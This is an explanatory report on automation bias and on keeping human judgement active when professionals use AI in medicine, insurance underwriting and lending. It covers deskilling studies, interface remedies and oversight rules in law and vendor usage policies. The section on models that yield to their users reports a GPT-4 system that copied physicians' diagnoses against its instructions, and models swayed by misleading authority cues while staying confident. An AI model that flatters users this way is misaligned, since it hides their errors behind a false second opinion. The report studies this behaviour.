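This explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, where patients in both groups recovered equally often whether or not the physicians treated them. On average, the physicians left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, of whom about 13 would have recovered. Yet they rated the useless drug at 47 for this group. Vinas and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of causality, in which people credit a treatment because treatment and recovery are both common. Some physicians may also have misunderstood the scale and reported the percentage of treated patients who recovered,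 since that was about 70% in both experiments.

The physicians had some reason to trust the labels. In the first experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, the two recovery rates would often differ by ten percentage points or more by chance alone, so one physician's results could not rule out a real difference. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody had told them that the AI was untested. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been a sensible response to this uncertainty.

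The problem may not be specific to AI. The same researchers had earlier found this pattern among members of the public who were not explicitly told that the labels came from an AI.

These experiments show that physicians can see dozens of outcomes and still believe a false classification, at least in an artificial task. The hotline workers in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores better, but they could check a score against the county's records rather than having to infer errors from later outcomes. An underwriter who has to learn from claims gets slower and less complete feedback than these physicians did, which suggests that underwriters may also fail to learn, but these experiments didn't test that.

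### Unaided detection after months with AI

Colonoscopy allows a more direct test of skill because a clinic can switch the AI off. An endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while AI software marks possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

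*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after, excluding each clinic's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived. Endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

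The study by Budzyń and colleagues was observational, so something other than AI could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, made this point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

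Poland also suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have been more rushed. Their total workload may not have grown, since they no longer did screening examinations, but the researchers had no record of how long each bowel inspection took.

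The results of examinations with AI also make it more plausible that patients or working conditions changed. In the second period, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, so there may have been fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that these trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because using it could make endoscopists worse at examinations without it. Their data can't show which explanation is right, and the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance.

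The fall in detection was uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. The two clinics with the highest initial rates fell furthest, as we would expect if those rates were partly due to luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not change.

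Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues defend their short study period by arguing that the skill of such experienced doctors was unlikely to change much within a few months. If so, it is harder to believe that AI eroded their skill in that time. A lapse in attention fits better, and the researchers suggest that endoscopists may have become less motivated and focused when the AI was off. They cite one experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

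*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before and while they used AI, and after their clinics removed it. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. It counted examinations that found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

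| | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poland, experienced** | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| **Norway, experienced** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Norway, less experienced** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian endoscopists' detection rate hardly changed. The less experienced group had a higher rate with AI. Their rate appeared to stay higher after the AI was removed, but the difference from their initial rate almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which endoscopist did each examination. The three with the lowest initial rates did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The trial therefore found neither a loss of skill nor lasting learning.

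The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. For experienced endoscopists, its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The trial would also miss a decline in finding growths smaller than 5 mm, and it had no comparison group that never used AI. The Norwegian endoscopists knew in the last phase that the AI was gone, whereas the Polish ones kept switching between days with and without it. If the Polish fall came from a lapse in attention, this difference might help explain why it did not appear in Norway.

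The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a third, more encouraging study, by Okumura and colleagues, with more than 4,700 colonoscopies at a single centre and three years of follow-up. They found no fall in unaided detection after AI was introduced. Endoscopists who already found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations improved at unaided detection, while those with lower rates neither improved nor declined. Developers of the AI system were on the research team, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The editorial also contrasts this result with a Polish decline "especially among less experienced endoscopists", but this is wrong because the Polish study had no inexperienced endoscopists.

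One study suggests that experienced endoscopists may lose their unaided skill, but two others do not support this. All three studies concern spotting growths on a screen. An underwriter pricing a factory or a physician choosing a drug uses different skills, which might fade faster or more slowly.

### Juniors who learn with the model

The less experienced endoscopists in Norway had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so their results only partly test Bainbridge's worry about operators who have never done the work by hand. Three of the seven also did too few examinations after the AI was removed to show much about their individual skill. As with the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, a trainee's results with AI can overstate how capable she will be without it.

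In underwriting, much of the concern is about routine cases, because the applications that software can approve most easily are also the ones a junior underwriter reads to learn what an ordinary file looks like. Suppose a junior used to read 1,500 files in her first year, 1,200 of them ordinary. If a model now handles the ordinary ones and she still reads 1,500 files, she gets five times as much practice with unusual cases. But she may find it harder to recognise what makes them unusual, or to notice when the model has treated an unusual case as ordinary.

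Which effect is larger depends on how the insurer trains her. In the September 2026 survey, commercial underwriters' biggest fear was the loss of senior judgement, but a survey of fears can't show whether juniors who train with AI become worse underwriters.

An insurer could investigate this with a version of the noise audit. Each year, it could ask its junior underwriters to price the same set of old files without the model, and compare their prices with those that earlier juniors gave at the same stage of their careers. In lines of business where claims arrive quickly, it could use files with known outcomes to find out whether the newer juniors' judgement was worse or just different.

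## Tests of ways to keep human judgement active

Telling people to be careful does not seem to be enough to make them check a model. Lyell's students had instructions to verify every alert, and the physicians in Qazi's first trial had just taken a course on judging a model's answers. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) summarises wider research on training people out of biases, most of which suggests that training fails unless it is very extensive, and that any benefit is limited to the subject taught. Researchers have therefore tried changing what people see, when they see it and which cases they decide.

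### Answering before seeing the advice

Software can make people work through a case themselves by hiding its suggestion until they have given an answer. In a 2021 paper, Buçinca and colleagues called this and several other designs "cognitive forcing functions" because they interrupt quick acceptance. People may then stick to their first answer, however, as the clinicians in Campagner's seven studies often seem to have done.

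Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared consulting a model before and after answering among 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases based on real patients, with help from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised. One group saw the model's diagnoses and proposed next steps before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise them. The system could also compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise each diagnosis.

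Physicians who saw the model's view before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the model's view and revising their answers. The difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of ten points. No group revised its answers without the model, so some of the second group's improvement may have come from taking a second look.

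On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the model's view first scored about nine points higher than those who answered first. This favours showing advice first when the model is good, and this one scored about 87% alone. But the researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice, so the trial can't show which order better protects physicians from a bad suggestion. Among those who answered first, scores for these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the model's view.

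Physicians who answered first took only slightly longer, averaging about 11.5 minutes per case compared with 10.5 in the other group. The gap grew to a minute and a half when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

Recording a person's first answer is also useful to an employer, whether or not it improves attention. If an insurer records an underwriter's decision before she sees the model's, it can later count how often she gave up a right answer or kept a wrong one.

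### Models that yield to their users

Letting the physician answer first created a different problem, because the model did not always disregard the physician's answers as instructed. Everett and colleagues took a random sample of 58 cases, 29 per group, and checked whether the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, and in 3% when the model had. They did this analysis after the trial and the sample is small, but the gap is very large.

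Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user. One likely cause is training on human ratings, since people may rate agreement more highly than correction.

Suppose a physician misdiagnoses 20 of 100 patients, and an independent model would disagree with her on 16 of those 20. If the model instead copies her diagnosis half the time, it will disagree on only eight. For the other eight of those 16, she will see a second opinion that appears to confirm her mistake.

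A model's agreement with a physician is valuable only if the model could have disagreed. In Amin's rare-disease example, the second flag was so valuable because it came from separate evidence. A model that merely repeats the physician's view adds nothing, yet almost all of Everett's physicians said seeing the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

Other experiments have found that misleading information in a question also sways models. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports that misleading cues made models less accurate, especially when the cue appeared to come from an authority. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models were less accurate when simulated patients had biased views of their own illness. Changing the models' instructions helped only a little, but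 adding a second model designed for reasoning restored most of the lost accuracy.

A hospital could avoid some of this by sending the model the facts of the case without the physician's diagnosis, and hiding the model's answer until the physician has given hers. This is harder in a clinic than in an experiment, because the model, like Penda's first tool, often reads notes that the physician wrote with a diagnosis already in mind.

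### Warnings about doubtful advice

If people knew which cases the model was most likely to get wrong, they could save their attention for those. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six written cases to 72 physicians who had AI training and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

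Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers produced these ratings by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

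This is direct evidence that a warning can help when advice is often wrong. But besides prompting physicians to think, each light gave them an assessment of the recommendation by three other models. If those models can detect errors, a hospital might do better to use them to correct the advice before a physician sees it. Physicians received the benchmark figure and the lights together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The overall gain also doesn't show how much good advice physicians rejected because of the warnings.

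Warnings are also less useful when the model is usually right. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 11% of red lights are false alarms. If 5% are wrong, about 70% are false alarms, and a physician may soon learn to ignore the light, as many do with drug alerts.

A green light can also do harm, as with Penda's green ticks on faulty treatment plans. Models from different companies can make the same mistake, in which case the light stays green.

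A model's stated confidence may be of little use, though asking for it would be cheaper than consulting three other models. In the study of dental and jaw radiology, when an authority had misled the models, their stated confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 models on 200 cases, in which the models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer that they did not know. On a score that combined accuracy with confidence, radiologists earned 989 of a possible 2,000 points and the best model earned 758.

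### Explanations and contradictions

Explanations give people something to check, but they have offered little protection in clinical experiments. In Jabbour's study, clinicians did badly with a biased model even when images showed what the model had relied on. Two field experiments in lending had better results.

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people and an algorithm evaluate loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the people had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. All four combinations showed complementarity, meaning the joint decisions were better than those of the people or the algorithm alone.

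Disagreements were most useful when the algorithm's recommendation seemed inconsistent with the reasons given for it. For example, it might recommend refusing a borrower but list his steady income and clean repayment record as the main factors. Evaluators were more likely to override these recommendations, and more likely to be right when they did. They also disagreed with the algorithm because they judged applicants differently, but this alone did not improve the joint decisions.

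In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu, one of the researchers, told ASU News that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small set of cases. When evaluators saw the algorithm's reasons, they did not disagree with it much more often, but their overrides became more selective. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

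According to the Arizona State University article, loan officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" AI recommendations. But when asked how the experiment had encouraged disagreement, Lu said the researchers had varied whether evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons. He also said too much disagreement made decisions worse. The result is therefore not a reason for lenders to tell staff to disagree more or to set them a target for overrides.

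Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. When people had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations, fewer borrowers defaulted than under the machine alone. With only one of the two, people did not improve on the machine's decisions. Lu and Zhang argue that the combination made evaluators think again. An unfamiliar factor in the explanation led them to other facts they had overlooked, and they used some of these to correct the machine's mistake.

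Wang's evaluators helped without explanations, but Lu and Zhang's did not. Lu and Zhang's result suggests that an explanation is most useful to someone who can compare it with a full file, which takes time. An underwriter who spends five minutes on a summary from Roy and Singh's agents would have the explanation but little to compare it with.

People may also avoid explanations that are available to them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with an AI's predictions of default. Those whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers. They avoided the explanations less when the researchers presented them as purely financial. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these would have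 made their decisions more accurate. Underwriters may therefore leave an explanation unread if they have to click to open it.

### Showing what the model leaves out

The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people predicted demand with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own prediction and the algorithm's in fixed proportions, so they followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something it didn't, and not closely enough when they knew nothing extra. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used, which is simpler than explaining each decision, reduced this mistake.

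An insurer could do this by noting beside the risk score, in one line, that the score covers prescriptions and blood pressure but not doctors' letters. An underwriter would then know that the letter about migraine is new information and that the high blood pressure is already in the score. Reading the line would take only seconds. However, nobody in these experiments was pricing insurance or treating a patient.

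She could also correct the model's inputs instead of its answer. The same introduction describes a large field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues at a US car-parts chain, where people could adjust the forecasts used by a stock-ordering algorithm. Profits rose by an average of 4.9%. The adjustments helped most with products that had high margins or a short sales history, where the algorithm had less to learn from.

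This is some support for having an underwriter enter a new fact into the model instead of adjusting the score herself, but that works only if the model has a field for the fact. For example, a model with no field for the reason behind a prescription can't use the letter about migraine.

### Coarser advice

Showing less of a model's prediction can sometimes improve a person's decisions. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying on time, and the model puts one applicant's chance at 60%. The loan officer has a mild doubt about his income, which the model has already taken into account. She counts the doubt again, lowers her estimate to 45% and refuses him. If the screen had shown only "above 50%", she might have guessed 75%, lowered that to 60% for the same doubt and approved him.

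A broad band can also prompt a person to use information the model lacks. Suppose the model gives another applicant a 95% chance of repaying, but he mentions that he lost his job yesterday, which lowers his true chance to 40%. An officer who sees "95%" may consider the matter settled. The less reassuring "above 50%" gives her more reason to take the lost job into account.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested coarser advice on 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists reviewed simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit. The researchers knew the outcomes of these applications, and the specialists earned a small bonus for each correct decision. They saw either no prediction, the model's exact probability, or only whether that probability was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

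The 50% threshold worked best. Specialists were four percentage points more accurate with it than with the exact probability, and six points more accurate than without AI. The improvement over the exact probability closed 40% of the gap between what they achieved and the best possible use of the information. They also decided about 7% faster.

However, the specialists' own reading of the application added nothing to the model's prediction in this experiment. They did better because they followed the model more closely, as in the first example above. This is good evidence that coarser advice can reduce under-reliance, but it does not show that people will use their own knowledge better, as in the second example.

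Coarser advice also hides useful information. An officer who sees "above 50%" can't tell a near-certain repayment from a borderline one, which matters if she has good evidence of her own. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite another experiment, on fact-checking by online participants, in which coarser predictions did no better than full ones. The two experiments used different tasks and people, so it is hard to know whether an insurer or a hospital would benefit from coarser advice.

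The best amount of detail may depend on the person. AI help improved men's accuracy almost four times as much as women's, because men were more willing to rely on it. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate, from a statistical model rather than a trial, that choosing a threshold for each specialist based on past decisions would add another 2.5 points on average.

### Dividing the cases

The remedies so far all have a person review the model's advice. Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist, propose that the model decide some cases alone while clinicians decide others without its help. Clinicians couldn't copy the model's suggestions because they wouldn't see them, and they wouldn't have to check hundreds of routine cases for rare mistakes.

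Rajpurkar also worked on an experiment that supports part of this argument. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while contextual information, which the AI did not have, did. If predictions don't help radiologists, a hospital gains little by having both a radiologist and a model assess every image. But the value of context is a reason to keep radiologists on the cases where context matters. The experiment varied the information radiologists received, so it did not test whether dividing cases between radiologists and the model improves results.

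Dividing cases between the model and people would let people spend more time on each case they review. An underwriter who reviews 100 files a day at five minutes each could spend 25 minutes on each of the 20 hardest if the model decided the other 80.

The result depends on how well the insurer sorts the applications. In the earlier example of routine and unusual applications, the model alone was wrong on 10%, and a perfect division reduced this to 8%. If the sorting rule misclassifies half of the unusual applications as routine, the error rate is 9%. The insurer then loses half of the benefit, and no underwriter reviews the misclassified applications.

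Insurers that use accelerated underwriting already divide cases to some extent, and so do lenders. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that Wells Fargo describes one of its credit scores as a way to send riskier applicants to more experienced specialists.

Risk may be the wrong basis for choosing which applications to refer to an underwriter. The car lender's machine had its largest advantage on risky borrowers, whereas the suppliers with a slider helped where the model had little data. An insurer might therefore do better to refer applications where the file contains little information, the documents conflict or a phone call could reveal something new. A high-risk applicant with a common illness and complete records may be better left to the model.

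Dreyfuss and Hoong object that an employer can't divide cases between a person and a model if a person must make every final decision. They add that division may waste information when the person and the model each have useful information about the same case. An underwriter who works without the score on referred files loses any information it could have added. An insurer could reduce this loss by showing her the score after she has recorded her own decision.

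The insurer would also have to check the cases it no longer refers. It could send a random sample of the applications cleared by the model to an underwriter who does not know which ones they are. Her decisions would show where she and the model differ, but the insurer would need fuller medical evidence to determine which of them is right.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence supports their use in underwriting or treatment. Remedies tested in experiments on real decisions rank highest, followed by those tested in randomised trials on hypothetical decisions.

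| Remedy | Best test | Result | Main cost or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanations with a full file** | Field experiments in lending | Better decisions than the algorithm alone | More to read |
| **Correcting the model's inputs** | Field experiment in retail | Profits up 4.9% | Not tested in underwriting or treatment |
| **Coarser advice** | Loan specialists, hypothetical decisions on past applications | Accuracy up four points over exact scores | Hides how strong the prediction is |
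| **Warnings about doubtful advice** | Physicians, vignettes only | Scores up 7.6 points | False alarms when the model is usually right |
| **Answering first** | Physicians, vignettes only | No clear difference from seeing advice first | About a minute per case, and the model may copy the person |
| **Listing the model's inputs** | Experiments on predicting demand | Better use of private information | Not tested in underwriting or treatment |
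| **Dividing the cases** | Radiology experiment that did not test division | Indirect support only | Nobody reviews the model's cases |

For a hospital that mainly wants its physicians to catch wrong advice, Qazi's second trial would come first instead, because its advice included planted errors, while the lending experiments measured the overall quality of decisions. The hospital could test the warnings further by keeping them on for a year and planting a few errors in simulated cases at the start and end. If physicians caught fewer errors at the end, they would probably have begun to ignore the warnings.

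## What laws, usage policies and court cases count as a human decision

Laws and contracts set a minimum for what the person making the decision has to do. The least demanding rules require only that a person takes part. Others require that the person can change the result, is competent to judge it, or examines the case. An underwriter who approves 300 recommendations an hour without opening a file takes part in every decision and may have full authority to change each one, but doesn't examine the cases.

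### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based "solely" on automated processing. A company can still automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract or if the person has explicitly consented. In those cases the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use health data, as most life-insurance decisions do.

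The word "solely" gives employers a reason to add a person who does nothing. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018, which say that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned a person who was refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also worried that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection,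 because the lender couldn't explain how the score was calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't have to if it hadn't made a decision.

An insurer that buys risk scores from another company could be in the same position as that lender. But the test depends on how closely people follow a score, not on whether they use their own judgement, so an insurer that feared the ruling could technically comply by encouraging pointless overrides.

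In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, which would make it easier for companies to automate decisions that a contract requires.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to make it possible for overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the insurer or hospital using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

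*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis of this awareness requirement, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address two causes of automation bias, the design of systems and the context of their use. For example, a software company can put a warning in its manual, but the hospital decides how many patients a physician sees in an hour. The requirement is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can check that the warning exists but can't easily check whether a physician is still aware of it at the end of a shift. Even a physician who is aware of it may miss errors, since students in Lyell's experiment missed dangerous prescriptions after being told that the alerts could be wrong.

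The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because it can't change the system's intended purpose, which determines the classification. A provider can claim an exemption for software that only does narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the software profiles people. A life-insurance risk score would almost certainly count as profiling, since it evaluates an individual's health.

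The EU AI Act's high-risk class covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The European Commission includes private long-term care insurance and policies that repay a loan if the borrower dies, but excludes car and home insurance. This category applies only to natural persons, so an AI agent that underwrites restaurants for an incorporated owner would normally fall outside it too. Treatment software can also be high-risk as part of a regulated medical device.

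The draft also excludes software that handles health-insurance claims, even though its output may affect whether a patient can use the insurance. A private insurer in Europe could therefore use a program much like the ones in the American lawsuits described below without having to meet Article 14, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them days before they were due to begin. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for systems such as insurance models and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date can stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which could give an insurer a reason to keep using an old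 model. The European Commission published its guidelines in May 2026 as a draft for consultation, so the details of what they cover could change.

### American rules for underwriting and treatment software

US states regulate insurance, and many have adopted a model bulletin on AI that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) issued in December 2023. Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to have a written programme for governing their AI systems, including those they buy from vendors. The bulletin doesn't require a person to make the final decision, but an insurer can consider how much humans take part in that decision when choosing how strict its controls should be.

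This is almost the opposite of the European Commission's position, because an insurer could justify lighter controls by adding an underwriter. Lighter controls make sense only if the underwriter corrects the model, because approving everything would leave the insurer with weaker controls and no added check.

A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside data or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate, for instance by race or disability. Since November 2023, life insurers there have also had to document how they govern such models and check them for discrimination. Because Colorado's rules focus on results, an underwriter's signature is not in itself a defence if the prices turn out to be discriminatory.

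In the United States, the most important test for treatment software is whether health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Under a 2016 law, software that passes this test can be exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medical devices. It must also meet other conditions, such as not analysing medical images.

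Dosing software would probably pass this part of the test if it displays the patient's weight, the latest kidney result and the formula, but probably not if it gives a dose without usable reasons. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA also treated software for urgent decisions as a device, because a clinician may have no time to review the advice. Since January 2026, the agency has generally not enforced device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

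The FDA's test applies only to the software. Software can avoid the FDA's own checks if it lets clinicians review the reasons for its advice, even if they never look at them. Clinicians who do look may still be misled, as in Jabbour's experiment, so the ability to review advice is weak evidence that anyone will review it properly.

### Laws on refusing care

Some states have written stricter rules for health insurers that refuse to pay for care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. That person must be competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case. An insurer can use AI, but the tool must account for the patient's own history and circumstances and can't rely only on group data.

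Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, comes closest to requiring real scrutiny. A medical director must individually review each refusal based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

A director who reads the program's recommendation and glances at the file might argue that she didn't rely "solely" on the recommendation. A regulator would need records of how long she spent, which documents she opened and what she decided before seeing the recommendation to prove otherwise. An insurer that hid the recommendation until she had made her own decision would have much better evidence that her judgement was independent.

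Both laws apply to refusals, so an insurer can still let software approve care. Wrong approvals cost the insurer money, while wrong refusals can leave a patient untreated.

### What AI developers require of their customers

Insurers and hospitals that build tools on a commercial language model also have to follow its developer's rules. In *Updating our Usage Policy*, a May 2024 announcement, Anthropic said that some decisions made with its models' help have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective that June, therefore required "a qualified professional in that field" to review such advice or decisions before the customer finalised them. This requirement applied to health care and to underwriting for life, health, property and other insurance.

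Armilla AI, which insures businesses against AI failures, objected in *Evolving Generative AI Usage Policies Create New Uncertainties for Insurers* that this wording appeared to cover every decision, regardless of the model's confidence. Insurers then could not automate the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones, which is how accelerated underwriting works.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the requirements to consumer-facing outputs, effective September 2025, and excluded dealings between businesses. This made it unclear whether the requirements apply to internal underwriting tools, because an applicant receives the insurer's price but never sees the recommendation that led the underwriter to it.

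The current text of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Its requirements are no longer limited to consumer-facing uses. They now apply both when advice reaches an individual and when an organisation uses a recommendation to make a decision about that individual, which seems to cover the underwriter's tool.

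Anthropic requires its customers to have a qualified person "meaningfully review" each recommendation on underwriting, pricing, diagnosis or treatment, and that person must have the authority to change it. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, plus a licence if the law requires one. It doesn't define "meaningfully". Customers must also tell the applicant or patient that AI was involved.

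Where the law allows it, Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or approving care that a clinician has ordered. The waiver doesn't cover reduced payments or approvals with conditions. It also doesn't cover any underwriting decision, even an offer at the best available price, so it only partly answers Armilla's objection.

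There is some reason to treat underwriting differently from claims. A customer whose claim is paid has the money, but an insurer can rescind a life-insurance policy years after issuing it. If an insurer accepts a man who concealed a heart condition and then rescinds his policy, his family may discover that they have no cover when they need it. However, a human reviewer with the same application form might also have missed the condition.

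The policy also exempts research, summaries and internal analysis that aren't the final recommendation. This exemption is large in practice, because omissions from a summary can determine the outcome of a case. An underwriter who relies on an incomplete summary still makes the recommendation herself, so the policy wouldn't apply.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) barred customers from automating "high-stakes decisions" in areas including insurance and medicine without human review. *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, replaces "decisions" with "actions", which it defines to include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person. The change matters for agents, which may take a consequential step, such as submitting a drug order, that no one describes as a decision. The rule doesn't specify what the reviewer must know or do. A separate clause requires "appropriate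 involvement by a licensed professional" when a tool gives people tailored advice that needs a licence.

The terms that accompany OpenAI's services contain a much broader restriction. They forbid customers to use what the model produces about someone in ways that could affect that individual legally or materially, and list insurance and medical decisions as examples. Read literally, this would rule out even a decision that a human had carefully reviewed. A hospital or insurer would therefore need to check which terms its contract includes.

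Both companies can suspend a customer that breaks their rules, but neither can easily see how long an underwriter spent on a file. Patients and applicants usually have no contract with the developer to enforce.

### How much each rule requires

The table compares what these rules require of the person.

| Rule | Authority to change the result | Competence | Scrutiny of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
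| **GDPR, with the 2018 guidelines** | Required | Required | Should consider all relevant data |
| **EU AI Act (from December 2027 for insurance)** | Required | Required | Must be able to interpret the output and stay aware of automation bias |
| **NAIC bulletin** | No human decision required | – | – |
| **FDA exemption** | Assumed | Health professional | Must be able to review the basis, but need not do so |
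| **California, refusals of care** | Professional makes the decision | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | Patient's own circumstances |
| **Arizona, refusals of care** | Medical director makes the decision | Medical director | Individual review and independent judgement |
| **Anthropic, from November 2026** | Required | Training or experience, and any legally required licence | "Meaningful" review, undefined |
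| **OpenAI, from November 2026** | Not specified | Not specified in the general rule | "Human review", undefined |

Rules can require authority and competence much more easily than scrutiny, because an employer can prove the first two with a job description and a licence. None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review or a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch. A fixed time would be a poor standard, since a simple claim may need ten seconds and a complicated one an hour. A minimum detection rate would be better, but the employer would have to run tests to measure it.

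### Two lawsuits about signatures

The best-known disputes over human review are about payment for care, not underwriting. They show what customers may allege when they think a reviewer signed off on a decision without properly reviewing it.

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, a large US health insurer, refused claims. A program called PxDx flagged claims where the procedure didn't match a diagnosis for which Cigna would pay for it, and doctors then signed the refusals. Over two months in 2022, the doctors reportedly refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

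Customers sued Cigna in federal court in California that July, alleging that its doctors had refused claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna replied that PxDx was simple code-matching software, not AI, and that it used the program for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care as a result. A refusal could still leave a patient with the bill.

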